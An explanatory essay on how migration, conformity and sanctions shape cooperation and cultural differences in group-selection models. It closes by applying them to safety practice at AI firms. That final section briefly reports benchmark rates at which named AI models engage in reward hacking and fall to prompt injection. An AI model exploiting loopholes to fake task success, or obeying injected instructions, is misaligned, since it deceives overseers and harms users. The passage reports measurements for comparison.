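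In one example, groups have four members, and cooperating costs 0.3 and produces a total benefit of 1, shared equally by the group. A cooperator gets back 0.25, so it loses 0.05 by cooperating, and cooperation disappears if everyone disperses at the same rate. When the dispersal response to cooperators could evolve, cooperation often took over. In simulations with 125 groups, the population stayed selfish when 5% of dispersers died. When 85% died, it switched back and forth between full cooperation and full defection, and the periods of cooperation were longer. The switches happen because members of a population without cooperators never have one to respond to, so selection cannot act on their response. The response then drifts until, by chance, it favours cooperators.

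Leaving selfish groups helps cooperators by sorting the types into different groups. Leaving cooperative groups also helps them, because it sends the gains from cooperation to places where those gains displace fewer relatives. This movement does not sort the types, and it may even make groups more alike, since dispersal reduces relatedness. F_ST, which measures genetic differences between groups, would therefore mislead on its own about how such movement affects cooperation.

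### Experiments with viruses and bacteria

Microbes reproduce fast enough for researchers to change only the route of migration and watch what evolves. *Unrestricted migration favours virulent pathogens* describes such experiments with T4, a virus that infects and kills the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The researchers kept the virus and its host in a network of small populations and either restricted migration spatially or left it unrestricted. Unrestricted migration favoured "rapacious" viruses, which enter and leave their hosts quickly. These viruses displace slower, more "prudent" ones when both share the same bacteria, but they destroy the bacteria so fast that they produce fewer new viruses in total. Restricted migration favoured viruses with low infectivity and low virulence. Mutations at a single place in the genome, rI, were enough to make a virus rapacious.

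The supply of fresh bacteria probably explains the difference. Rapacious viruses soon run out of hosts where they are, and unrestricted migration keeps carrying them to populations that still have some. If they can reach only neighbouring populations, they are more likely to arrive where other rapacious viruses have already killed the bacteria. Akdeniz and van Veelen found that local competition between groups hinders cooperation, so local movement can help or hinder cooperation, depending on what the groups compete for. The experiment is useful evidence about natural infections because rapacious viruses evolved on their own during it. But the researchers controlled the layout and the migration, so it cannot show how local a particular pathogen's movement must be for restraint to be favoured.

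Cooperation can survive even complete mixing if the mixed individuals then settle in very small groups, as in the haystack model. Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009), in *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, tested this with two engineered strains of *E. coli*. Producers make a molecule that passes freely between cells and switches on an antibiotic resistance gene. Non-producers carry the same gene and respond to the molecule without the burden of making it.

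Chuang and colleagues prepared cultures with 0% to 100% producers and grew them in the antibiotic for 12 to 13 hours. Non-producers grew faster in every mixed culture, but cultures with more producers grew larger. The researchers then pooled equal volumes of the ten mixed cultures. In 19 trials, the producers' share of the pool rose by an average of 10.5 percentage points, although it had not risen in any of the cultures.

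In this test, the researchers had created the differences between groups themselves. To see whether chance could also create them, they diluted an equal mixture of the strains into 288 wells so strongly that the number of founding cells varied at random. The cells multiplied without the antibiotic, then grew in it for 12 hours, and the researchers pooled all the wells. Producers increased overall if the average number of founders was small enough. With an average of one founder per well, for example, about 58% of occupied wells would have a single founder and so contain only one type. When Chuang and colleagues started with 10% producers and repeated the cycle, producers rose to more than 95% within several rounds.

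This is strong evidence that regrouping can reverse the direction of selection in living cells, because the strains were built to differ in little besides production. It is weaker evidence about natural bacteria, because the researchers did the regrouping themselves. In nature, something else would have to mix the cells repeatedly and scatter them in ones and twos, and do so before the cultures stop growing. If cultures grow until they stop, those with 20% and 80% producers reach similar sizes, and producers no longer gain.

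### Patterns of movement compared

| Pattern of movement | Effect on between-group variance | Effect on cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Random members move to random groups | Shrinks by a factor of (1 − m)² per generation until drift balances it | Raises the b/c that unconditional altruism needs |
| Members move only to neighbouring groups | Groups stay more different, especially along a line or circle | Favoured restraint in T4; can hinder altruism if neighbours also compete |
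| Productive groups send more migrants to unproductive ones | Rises for neutral genes in Wade's experiment; may fall for the trait that makes groups productive | Spreads altruism in Rogers's model only if g/c is about as large as group size or larger |
| Relatives travel together | Ratio to within-group variance rises, by up to three times in Rogers's human example | Lowers the b/c that altruism needs |
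| Migrants follow one another to the same group | Receiving group becomes a copy of the sending group | Lowers the threshold from 10.1 to 1.1 for 100 groups of ten, if migration is very rare |
| Cooperators leave groups of defectors | Rises if they join other cooperators | Favours cooperation |
| More young leave cooperative groups | Probably falls, because dispersal lowers relatedness | Can favour cooperation by reducing competition among relatives |
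| Everyone mixes, then settles in new groups | Depends on the number of founders: F_ST is 1/n for n independent founders | Favours cooperation if founders are few and groups separate again before they stop growing |

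## Why can customs stay different when people move?

People who move to another group bring both their genes and their habits, but only the habits can change after they arrive. Acculturation is when newcomers adopt the habits of the group they join, as a new employee picks up a firm's routines. If acculturation is fast enough, groups can keep different customs even after migration has thoroughly mixed their genes. *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences* (Henrich and Boyd, 1998) gives the Amish farmers of Lancaster, Pennsylvania, as an example of customs surviving close contact. The Amish differ from their neighbours in religion, dress, child-rearing and farming, although they deal with them all the time.

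Acculturation is usually partial and takes more than one generation. Mesoudi (2018), in *Migration, acculturation, and the maintenance of between-group cultural variation*, reviewed studies that compare migrants and their descendants with the rest of the population. In Britain, the children of Bangladeshi migrants had moved about halfway from their parents' level of collectivism to the local level, but their religiosity had hardly changed. Among migrants to the United States, 13 of 26 attitudes had shifted at least halfway by the second generation, and 23 by the fourth. Kunst and Mesoudi (2024), in *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change*, report that most migrants keep part of their heritage culture and adopt part of the local one.

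Learning from other people does not by itself preserve differences between groups. Henrich and Boyd imagine two neighbouring groups with different ideas about the proper bride price. In each, 95% of people learn their own group's view and 5% learn the other's. This mixing erodes differences in customs just as migration erodes genetic differences. Henrich and Boyd put the loss at 5% per generation, but each group moves 5% of the way towards the other, so the gap shrinks by 10% per generation and halves in under seven generations. Customs can outlast this much mixing only if something favours the local custom over the imported one.

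### How different are neighbouring societies?

F_ST can be calculated for customs as well as genes, because it only measures how much of the variation lies between groups. Bell, Richerson and McElreath (2009), in *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope for the evolution of large-scale human prosociality*, compared cultural and genetic F_ST for neighbouring societies. Their cultural data came from the World Values Survey, in which people in many countries answer the same questions.

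In their condition for altruism, the group's net gain (b − c) divided by the individual's cost (c) must exceed (1 − F_ST)/F_ST. Khan's *Unitary mindfulness in collective action* gives this threshold at the median F_ST as 14.15 for culture and 311.5 for genes, which correspond to F_ST values of about 0.066 and 0.003. The ratio b/c must therefore exceed about 15 for culture and 313 for genes. Selection among neighbouring nations thus needs a benefit only about one-twentieth as large if altruism is a custom rather than genetic, though fifteen times the cost is still a large benefit.

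The genetic figure may not hold for the distant past. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that early human populations were much smaller than modern nations, so drift would have made them differ more. The economist Samuel Bowles, who argued for genetic group selection in early humans, had used an F_ST of 0.076. At that value, b/c needs to exceed only 13, which is lower than the threshold for culture calculated from the survey data. Bell and colleagues reply that data from living populations do not support such a high figure for neighbouring groups. There are no survey data from the last ice age, so the cultural figure for that period is uncertain too.

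Surveys are also an imperfect measure of customs today. They record what people say they value, which may differ from what they do when acting on those values requires a sacrifice. Some differences between countries may come from their laws or incomes, and would disappear if those changed. Cognition and Culture's *The cultural group selection hypothesis* quotes Bell and colleagues as saying they have good reasons to think their cultural figures are too low. One reason could be that a questionnaire suitable for every country leaves out customs that only one country has.

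An average F_ST is also a poor guide to any particular custom. Mesoudi cites a study in which the F_ST of various attitudes ranged from 0.008, which would require a b/c of 125, to 0.612, which would require only 1.6.

### Following the local majority

Conformity is one force that favours local customs. In this field, it means adopting the most common custom with a probability greater than its share among the people observed. If 70% of the people someone observes shake hands, a person who copies one of them at random has a 70% chance of shaking hands, while a conformist has a higher chance.

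Mesoudi added conformity to Wright's island model to find out how much of it would offset migration. The model starts with five groups, each with its own custom, so F_ST is initially 1. In each time step, after migration, everyone, including newcomers, observes n randomly chosen members of their current group. With probability a, which Mesoudi calls the strength of acculturation, an individual adopts the most common custom in this sample. Otherwise, the individual copies a random member of the sample.

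| Migration rate m | Steps until differences vanish without conformity | F_ST that conformity maintains (n = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 300 | about 0.35 if a = 0.02; about 0.87 if a = 0.1 |
| 0.1 | about 30 | about 0.35 if a = 0.2 |
| 0.3 | about 10 | below 1 even if a = 1 |

An F_ST of 0.35 means about 67.3% of each group follow its own custom, while the rest follow one of the other four. When m is 0.1, migration lowers the local custom's share to 62.6%. At that share, a person who observes five members and adopts the most common custom will choose the local one 86.2% of the time, with ties split evenly. One fifth of learning follows this rule and four fifths is random copying, so learning brings the local share back to 0.2 × 86.2% + 0.8 × 62.6%, or 67.3%.

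This calculation does not depend on group size. A neutral gene in groups of 1,000 with the same migration rate would have an F_ST of only about 0.005, because large groups drift slowly. Conformity can keep even very large groups different, so it might explain differences between whole societies.

The number of people each learner observes matters because a small sample often misrepresents a group with many newcomers. At a migration rate of 0.3, conformity of any strength failed to preserve differences between groups when learners observed only three people. Mesoudi found that no amount of acculturation could preserve these differences above a rate of about 0.5.

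Conformity also has less effect if people mainly spend time with those who share their customs. A migrant who sees only fellow migrants sees only the imported custom, so following the majority means keeping it. In the model, if a fraction r of learning takes place in such uniform company, conformity of strength a has the effect of a × (1 − r). With r at 0.5, a strength of 0.2 has the effect of 0.1. That is too weak to preserve any differences when m is 0.1 and n is 5, since the same calculation as before gives a minimum of about 0.15.

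Since migrant families often move about halfway towards local values in a generation, Mesoudi tentatively concludes that real acculturation is easily strong enough to maintain traditions. He rightly calls this a very loose comparison. If acculturation strength, a, were 0.5, his model would give an F_ST of about 0.8 at a migration rate of 0.1, roughly ten times the average in the World Values Survey. The studies also show only that migrants' descendants change, not whether they change by following the majority. They might instead learn from teachers, celebrities or whoever seems successful.

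### Customs that cost something

The five customs in this model were equally good. In a second model, Mesoudi studied a cooperative custom that lowers each follower's payoff by c and adds b to the group's total. One group starts with only cooperators, and everyone outside it defects. Outsiders move in and replace cooperators, and this happens faster when the group is better off.

With migration alone, cooperation took several thousand steps to disappear, because the group attracted fewer newcomers as it became poorer. Adding weak conformity (a = 0.1) cut this to about 100 steps at migration rates of up to 0.1, because conformity also worked against cooperators once they were a minority. With stronger conformity (a ≈ 0.4), cooperation survived. The group nearly always ended up with either more than 80% cooperators or none.

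People also copy those who do well, and defectors do better than the cooperators around them. Mesoudi therefore let cooperators punish defectors. A defector loses v when everyone else cooperates, and proportionally less when fewer do. A cooperator pays up to u for punishing, depending on how many defectors there are. If p is the share of cooperators, they earn more than defectors when

p > (c + u)/(v + u)

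With c at 0.2, u at 0.1 and v at 0.5, copying successful people strengthens cooperation if more than 50% of people cooperate and destroys it if fewer do. Raising v to 1 lowers this threshold to 27%, while reducing v to 0.25 raises it to 86%. If v is less than c, defectors always do better. Conformity alone can thus preserve a costly custom if people pay little attention to who is doing well, but otherwise the custom needs sanctions.

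With effective sanctions, cooperation is also no longer altruistic in a group where almost everyone cooperates. A defector there saves 0.2 but loses 0.5, so cooperators do better. The condition b/c > 1/F_ST does not apply to such a group, because it assumes that cooperators always do worse than their neighbours. Someone still has to do the punishing, and a cooperator who leaves that to others does better than one who punishes. Mesoudi assumes that the group has already solved this problem.

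His assumption that every newcomer defects is deliberately extreme. He cites a study by Eugen Dimant and colleagues which found that immigration in general did not affect corruption in the receiving country, though immigration from very corrupt countries raised it slightly and the effect faded over time.

### Conformity or sanctions?

Manning, Thompson and Morgan (2024), in *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors, is predicted to sustain cultural*, doubt that conformity sustains even customs that carry no disadvantage. They argue that people everywhere share certain biases, such as finding some ideas easier to remember or some colours more threatening. Each time people learn a custom, these biases change it slightly, and because the biases are the same in every group, the groups' customs become more alike.

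In their model, people choose a value on a scale, such as how much to contribute to a common fund. Each learner observes several members of the group and combines what they do with the shared bias. Leaving out differences in success, if the bias has a weight w, the group's average u becomes

u′ = (1 − w) × u + w × (the value the bias favours)

This has the same form as the equation for migration, with the bias in place of the migrant pool. A bias with a weight of 1% would halve the differences between groups in about 69 generations, even if nobody moved. Conformity makes the members of a group more alike, which gives their example more weight, but it does not move the average back. It can preserve differences only if it is strong or there is no bias. Mesoudi's customs were neutral, with no bias against them, which is partly why so little conformity was enough.

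Manning and colleagues then let learners pay more attention to successful people. If the environment determines what succeeds, each group settles between the value that suits its environment and the value that the bias favours, wherever it started. This can explain why people in the Arctic wear furs and people elsewhere do not, but not why two groups in the same environment have different customs.

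Customs can stay different when people move because of norm reinforcement, which means rewarding people who follow a group's norms or penalising those who break them. Among the Turkana of East Africa, men who avoid dangerous cattle raids are beaten by other men of their age. Among the Ache of Paraguay, teenage boys who join a hunt receive an adult's share of the meat, and those who stay behind may get nothing. These rewards and penalties make the group's existing behaviour the most successful, so people who copy success adopt the local custom. In the model, this created and maintained arbitrary differences between groups, and a group's earlier traditions continued to influence its behaviour after that behaviour had changed.

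Manning and colleagues also note that researchers have reported conformity in primates, birds and even fruit flies, but that lasting differences in tradition and the enforcement of norms are both rare outside humans. The comparison is suggestive, though humans also differ from fruit flies in many other ways that affect traditions. Conformity still matters in the model, where reinforcement made it better at preserving differences. The case for reinforcement seems stronger for costly cooperation than for arbitrary customs, because people in every group are tempted not to cooperate, which pushes all groups in the same direction, as a shared bias does.

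### When contact spreads a better custom

Contact between groups can wear customs down, but in models by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson it also spreads customs that benefit the group. Their 2002 model has two norms. Whichever norm is common in a group gives individuals there the higher payoff, but one norm makes the whole group better off than the other does. People compare themselves with others, sometimes from a neighbouring group, and tend to copy those with higher payoffs.

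Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation*, use a rule of this kind in which a person adopts the other's norm with probability

½ × [1 + β × (the other's payoff − own payoff)]

where β is the strength of the bias towards success. Suppose members of the better-off group earn 1 more than their neighbours and β is 0.5. Neighbours who compare themselves with them adopt their norm 75% of the time, while comparisons in the other direction lead to adoption only 25% of the time. The better norm therefore crosses the border three times as often. Once it is common enough among the neighbours to pay there too, copying within the group does the rest. No group has to die out, and without contact the norm would never leave the group where it arose.

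People can also move to a group with a better norm instead of copying the norm. Boyd and Richerson modelled this in 2009, with migrants who prefer successful groups. In Mesoudi's model, defectors also move from poor groups to rich ones, and they can destroy the cooperation that attracted them. The outcome depends on whether newcomers adopt the local norm faster than more newcomers arrive.

The contrast with genes is greatest when a whole group joins another. Suppose two groups of 100 differ completely in both a gene and a custom. If the group with the less successful custom breaks up and its members join the other, there are still 100 carriers of each version of the gene. But if the refugees adopt their hosts' custom, its following grows from 100 to 200, although nobody has died or had extra children. *Prosociality in large human groups more* (Bownds, 2009) quotes Bell and colleagues' conclusion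 that routinely absorbing failed groups would keep the genetic F_ST between neighbours very low and still allow effective selection among their cultures.

### Does copying make altruism harder?

Laurent Lehmann, Marcus Feldman and colleagues challenged this view in four papers in 2007 and 2008. In one, they compared altruism that children inherit from their parents with altruism that people copy from those with higher payoffs, and found that altruism evolved under a narrower range of conditions when people copied it. Boyd and colleagues explain that when children inherit altruism, altruistic groups send out more emigrants, whose descendants compete less with one another.

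Another way to see the problem is to apply Price's method to the copying rule. Comparisons within a group reveal only the altruist's cost, and the benefit shows up only in comparisons with outsiders. If these are a fraction m of all comparisons and groups are large, the expected change in the altruists' share is

ΔP = β × [m × (b − c) × V_between − c × V_within]

The term that favours altruists is now multiplied by m. With an F_ST of 0.2 and 2% of comparisons across groups, b/c must exceed 201, whereas b/c > 1/F_ST would require only 5. (Parental inheritance would also require more than 5 if groups have a fixed size, as they do in Lehmann's model.)

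Boyd and colleagues reply that they never claimed every kind of cultural transmission favours cooperation. They disagree with Lehmann's assumptions, above all the assumption that copying is too weak to affect how much groups differ. To show its effect, they simulated 500 groups of 100 people with two norms, each of which paid better where it was common. Half the groups started with each norm, and people looked outside their group 2% of the time. Relatedness, which is about the same as F_ST for groups this large, fell to around 0.2 with a weak bias towards copying successful people, close to what Lehmann's approximation predicts. It stayed around 0.8 when the bias was strong.

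The simulation shows that fast copying can preserve differences, but not that cooperation will spread, because neither norm benefited the group. A high F_ST would not be enough for true altruism either, since even at 0.8 the equation above requires b/c to exceed 13.5. The decisive difference from altruism is that people already benefit from following Boyd and Richerson's norms where they are common, thanks to reputation or punishment, so selection within those groups supports the norms. Boyd and colleagues say that altruistic variants cannot spread in the 2002 model.

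Lehmann and colleagues also analysed norms that benefit people where they are common, again with weak copying. Groups then stay close to the population average, so a good norm that is rare overall will seldom be common enough in any group to benefit its members. The layout of the groups probably matters too. Boyd and Richerson placed groups next to one another, so people beside a successful group often see its norm. In Lehmann and colleagues' model, people observe all other groups equally, so if one group in a hundred has the better norm, only about 1% of the outsiders they observe will follow it.

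The two sides also made different modeling choices in the other papers. Lehmann and Feldman found that conformity did not help altruism, but the groups in their model mixed completely in every generation, so no group could keep a custom of its own. Another paper concluded that punishment of non-cooperators cannot evolve unless people inherit it together with cooperation. Boyd and colleagues say that this model left out the possibility that less cooperative groups die out more often.

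Boyd and colleagues regard the disagreement as a factual one about how fast people take up local norms compared with how fast outside norms arrive. They cite evidence that new practices often spread through a whole group in less than a generation, and they think Lehmann's models may still describe cooperation on a smaller scale. The relative speed probably also differs from custom to custom. Among Tongan Americans born in the United States, the estimated rate of acculturation was about zero for adoption between siblings and as high as 0.87 for the ranking of family lines. Lehmann's assumption fits the first custom much better than the second.

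## Do AI firms differ in safety practice, and does competition act on the differences?

A firm's working habits are also customs, because newcomers learn them and they can outlast the people who started them. An AI developer's habits include its safety practice, meaning what it does to test, restrict, secure and document its models. If firms with better safety practice grew faster than the rest, competition could spread that practice much as group selection spreads altruism, and anything that made firms more alike would weaken this effect. The reasoning applies only if firms are similar enough to the groups in models of group selection.

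### Selection theory applied to AI

Several works apply natural selection to AI, but mostly to the systems, with the firms that build them treated mainly as part of the environment. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that competition will determine which features of AI systems get copied most, and that a population with those features is likely to be dangerous to people. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and some variants spread faster than others. It argues that AI systems meet these conditions because developers build new models on their most successful old ones and rivals imitate those. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds consumers and regulators, whose choices also affect which models people use, copy or ban.

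*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) comes closer. It treats a firm's routines as the counterpart of genes and writes a Price equation for firms that employ both people and AI agents. The equation has one term for selection between groups, separate terms for selection among the people and among the AI agents inside them, and further terms for the effects of each on the other. The aim is to explain how a firm can get its agents to serve its objectives. That is separate from whether those objectives are good for anyone outside the firm, which is often the important question for AI safety.

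*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) simulates people who either use AI as an adviser or let it do most of the work. Letting AI do the work halves the average error in learning a skill, but it also halves the spread of results, and progress depends on a few people doing unusually well. Using AI as an adviser cuts the error by 20% and the spread by only 5%. Populations that use AI as an adviser start out behind but overtake the others after 18 generations. However, individuals copy whoever is more skilled at the moment, so in a mixed population everyone ends up leaving the work to AI. Adviser use can win only through competition between groups with strong boundaries. This is the familiar effect of migration, but the model covers people who use AI, not the companies that develop it.

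No published work appears to use multilevel selection to explain AI developers' safety practices. The comparison below extends the biological models to a case they were not built for, and nobody has tested it.

### What corresponds to what?

| In the models | At AI firms | Where the match is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Group | Firm | There are about a dozen firms, not hundreds |
| Member | Employee, team or project | Leaders can overrule members |
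| Trait | A safety practice | One rule may bind the whole firm, leaving no variation inside it |
| Reproduction | Growth in customers, revenue and staff; imitation by rivals | Rivals can copy a firm that is not growing |
| Generation | Nothing obvious | A firm can change its policy on any day |
| Migration | Movement of staff, models and methods | A method can reach a rival without leaving its first owner |

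There are few AI firms, so chance is important. Traulsen and Nowak's threshold for cooperation, by contrast, assumes many groups. With ten firms, one merger or change of chief executive could outweigh years of slightly faster growth by the more careful firms.

Deliberate choice is a more serious problem. A mouse in a haystack cannot decide to become an altruist because the next haystack is doing well, but a firm can rewrite its safety policy after reading a rival's. The Price equation has room for this in the term that the altruism example left out, because offspring there copied their parents perfectly. Let z be a firm's score for safety practice, w its growth, and Δz the change it makes to its own practice. If Z is the average score, with larger firms counting for more, and W the average growth, then

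W × ΔZ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

where E stands for an average over firms. The covariance is the part due to competition: it is positive if firms with higher scores grow faster. The last term contains everything that firms change about themselves.

If two firms of equal size have safety scores of 3 and 1, and the better one grows 20% more than the other, the size-weighted average rises from 2 to about 2.09. If they instead grow equally but one raises its score by 0.2, the average rises to 2.1. A modest policy revision, which a firm can make in an afternoon, can therefore raise the average as much as a large growth advantage.

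The equation works over any interval, but predictions require generations. A migration rate of 10% per generation has a definite effect on F_ST, whereas a firm has no natural unit of time for measuring how much of it newcomers replace and how much it has grown. Calculating F_ST also requires data on how much practice varies between teams inside a firm. Published comparisons grade whole firms, so they can show only the between-group variance.

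### Who pays for safety?

Suppose a team that tests its work thoroughly ships later and gets less credit than other teams in its firm, while the whole firm benefits from fewer failures. This is altruism as the earlier models define it, with teams as the individuals. Competition between firms favours thorough testing, even though the teams that do it lose out to others in the same firm. As with the two groups of a hundred, the practice becomes more common overall only while firms differ enough in how common it is. If it were equally common in every firm, competition between firms would no longer favour it.

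A firm's managers can promote the careful team or make the tests compulsory, a remedy that the mice lacked. Either step removes the team's disadvantage relative to its colleagues, so the practice can survive inside the firm whatever other firms do. Sanctions had the same effect in Mesoudi's model of customs that disadvantage the people who follow them.

Other practices cost the firm and benefit outsiders. A developer that delays a model because it might help someone make a weapon loses sales, and most of the people it protects are not its customers. Let p be the share of a firm's projects that follow such a practice, and suppose the firm as a whole bears the cost, so that all its projects grow at the rate 1 − c × p. Projects inside a firm then do equally well, and only the differences between firms matter:

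W × ΔP = −c × V_between

When c is 0.1 and two firms of equal size are at 80% and 20%, the overall share falls from 50% to 49.1% in one period. When the firms are at 55% and 45%, it falls only to 49.97%. Making firms more alike now protects the practice, because competition has smaller differences to act on.

Levelling does not give this protection if the careful teams bear the cost themselves and nobody in the firm gains, because the loss is then −c × V_total, where V_total is the total variance, which levelling does not change. Levelling stops customers and investors from choosing between firms, but it does not stop all the firms from dropping the practice.

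A practice can move from one case to the other when courts, regulators or customers make the firm pay for harm. All three do this to some extent, so which case a practice falls into depends on who currently bears the cost.

### Grades for nine firms

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the Summer 2026 edition, still the newest in early December, staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection of whistleblowers. Seven outside experts each graded the firms in the areas they knew. They used absolute standards and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area and then across areas, on the American scale where an A is 4, a C is 2 and an F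 is 0.

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the AI evaluation organisation METR compares the twelve safety policies that AI firms had published by December 2025. It looks for nine elements in them, including capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards, protection of model weights, and conditions for halting development.

| Firm | Index grade, Winter 2025 | Index grade, Summer 2026 | Score, Summer 2026 | METR's nine elements in its policy |
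|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | 9 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | 9 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | 9 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | No published policy |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | No published policy |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | 6 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No published policy |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No published policy |

The nine firms' scores average 1.27, with a standard deviation of 0.8, so the firms do differ. With so few firms, one firm's score can noticeably change the average. If only Anthropic's score fell to Mistral's, the average would drop to 1.02.

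These grades show no sign that firms are becoming alike. The first edition, in 2024, covered six firms. *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes the magazine IEEE Spectrum, gives Anthropic a C and the other five D+ or lower, with Meta failing. The Winter 2025 edition covered eight firms. Cumming (2025) announced it in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* and wrote that the top performers were widening the gap. Between that edition and Summer 2026, the standard deviation of the eight firms' letter grades rose from about 0.6 grade points to 0.85.

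Part of that rise comes from rounding, since xAI's 0.65 counts as zero once it becomes an F. The eight firms' exact summer scores have a standard deviation of 0.77. The institute also changed its method a little, adding indicators for military use and serious incidents and one expert to the panel. xAI had answered the institute's survey in earlier editions but did not this time. OpenAI's fall from C+ to C may mean very little, because it scored 2.28 and a C+ begins at 2.3 (one line of the Index gives it a C+).

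A larger uncertainty is how much of the spread in scores reflects safety practice and how much reflects openness. The institute relies mainly on what firms disclose and says that it cannot verify their claims. For instance, it could not assess how much firms spend on protecting their weights, because they rarely publish this. Only five of the nine firms answered the survey, and four of those five have the four highest scores. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral, when asked about its last place, told AFP that the framework does not suit its approach. Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify.

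### Policy and practice

The published policies are much more alike than the grades. By METR's count, six of the twelve contain all nine elements, and all twelve contain measures against misuse of deployed models, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates. The policies most often omit thorough attempts to bring out a model's full capabilities, which seven include, and conditions for halting development, which eight include.

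Comparing AI firms by their policies alone would underestimate their differences. Meta's policy has the same nine elements as Anthropic's, but Meta scored half as much on the Index, partly because of matters outside the policy. For example, reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a critic, although its whistleblowing policy looked reasonable. xAI's policy includes conditions for halting deployment, but the Index reviewers called its thresholds "effectively non-binding" because no procedure connects a breach to a decision.

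Tests of the models themselves avoid some of this difficulty. In December 2026 the start-up Gray Swan published a tracker with 17 benchmarks, described in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Another measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, against 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia.

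So Google ranks near the bottom on one test and at the top on the other. The comparison is loose because the models and tests were different, but it suggests that a single grade per firm hides a good deal of variation within firms. Safety practice also includes protecting model weights from theft, which tests of model behaviour don't measure.

### Do customers, courts and employers reward it?

Customers have a direct interest in some kinds of safety. A business that lets a model read its email suffers if strangers can give the model instructions, and one that pays for working software does not want the model to fake test results. Firms that prevent these failures should win business. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, hopes that the tracker will start a "race to the top", though it is too new to have had much effect. Customers have less reason to pay for safeguards against biological weapons,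 and Gray Swan found that those safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

After an incident, a firm may have to pay for the harm it caused others. The Index mentions a jury finding of $375 million against Meta over children's safety, and lawsuits over deaths that families link to chatbots from OpenAI and Character.ai. The Character.ai litigation also involves Google. Such lawsuits give firms a reason to protect users, but they are less useful against a harm that has never happened, or one so large that no company could pay for it.

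Anthropic, which has the highest grade, reported revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, according to the newsletter writer Zvi in *AI #190*, and sold shares to the public for the first time in November. Its safety practice has evidently not ruined it, but a positive covariance between safety practice and growth would not show that one caused the other. Customers may just like the models. Zvi wrote in *AI #197* that he kept using Claude Opus 5.5 after GPT-6.2 Astra came out because he found the new model less useful in many ways, not because of safety practice.

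Anthropic is also the clearest example of restraint that lost a firm business. It refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. NDTV reports that a Pentagon ban followed. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all dropped earlier bans on military work, and xAI offers its systems to the military "without ideological constraints". We would expect this shift if restraint loses contracts, although a change in political views could also explain it.

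Employees who raise safety concerns may suffer for it. The Index reviewers cite an alleged firing at OpenAI, complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind, and retaliation at Alibaba Cloud against an employee who had reported a sexual assault. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, and in Zvi's view it gave no good explanation. If employees who report problems do worse than those who keep quiet, selection inside the firm works against reporting, even when the reports would help the firm. Of the nine firms, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. None of these cases is evidence that protecting critics helps a firm recruit.

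The grades by subject only partly fit the distinction. Firms score worst on existential safety, meaning preparation for AI that could escape human control. The best grade is D+, and six of the nine firms fail. This fits, because the benefits would go to everyone and no firm can charge for them, but the problem is also technically unsolved, which would lower the grades even if safety were profitable. The best grades, up to B+, are for sharing information, which doesn't fit, because that also mostly benefits outsiders. A simpler explanation for both results may be that publishing a document is easier than solving a technical problem.

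### Growing alike without mixing

Firms can converge even if no employee, model or method passes between them, because they react to the same rivals, laws and agreements. A study that ignored these causes would overestimate the effect of mixing.

Competition has already weakened promises to stop. Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to pausing on its own if its safeguards proved inadequate. It then adopted a weaker commitment that depends on what competitors do. METR's comparison used the older version of the policy, and METR's *Published company policies* now lists version 3.1. The Index reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or voided their pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that this voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have put a lasting alternative in place.

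By METR's count, these four were the only firms of the nine in the Index whose policies set conditions for halting development. If a conditional pledge counts as no pledge, which is a harsh standard, the number has fallen from four to zero and the firms are now alike in this respect. Each firm changed its own policy. No careful firm failed and was replaced by a careless one, and nothing migrated, so the whole change falls in the last term of the Price equation.

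The new pledges resemble the strategy that took over in the simulations of conditional cooperation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each said they would support a pause, but only if well-resourced firms in several countries stopped at the same time on terms that all could verify. None has promised to go first. In the simulations, more cooperative groups could replace those where a free-rider had ended cooperation. The AI industry has no such remedy, because the firms correspond to the individuals and the whole industry to a single group, with no other group to replace it.

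Legal minimums narrow the differences between firms by raising the standards of the weakest. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to measurable tiers of risk. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The Index reviewers also used two other state laws, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, as a baseline. As deadlines in Europe and the United States approached, five of the nine firms published or expanded their frameworks. Competition also narrowed the gap in pause pledges, but it did so by lowering the commitments of the strongest firms. The variance would shrink in both cases, so the average is needed to tell them apart.

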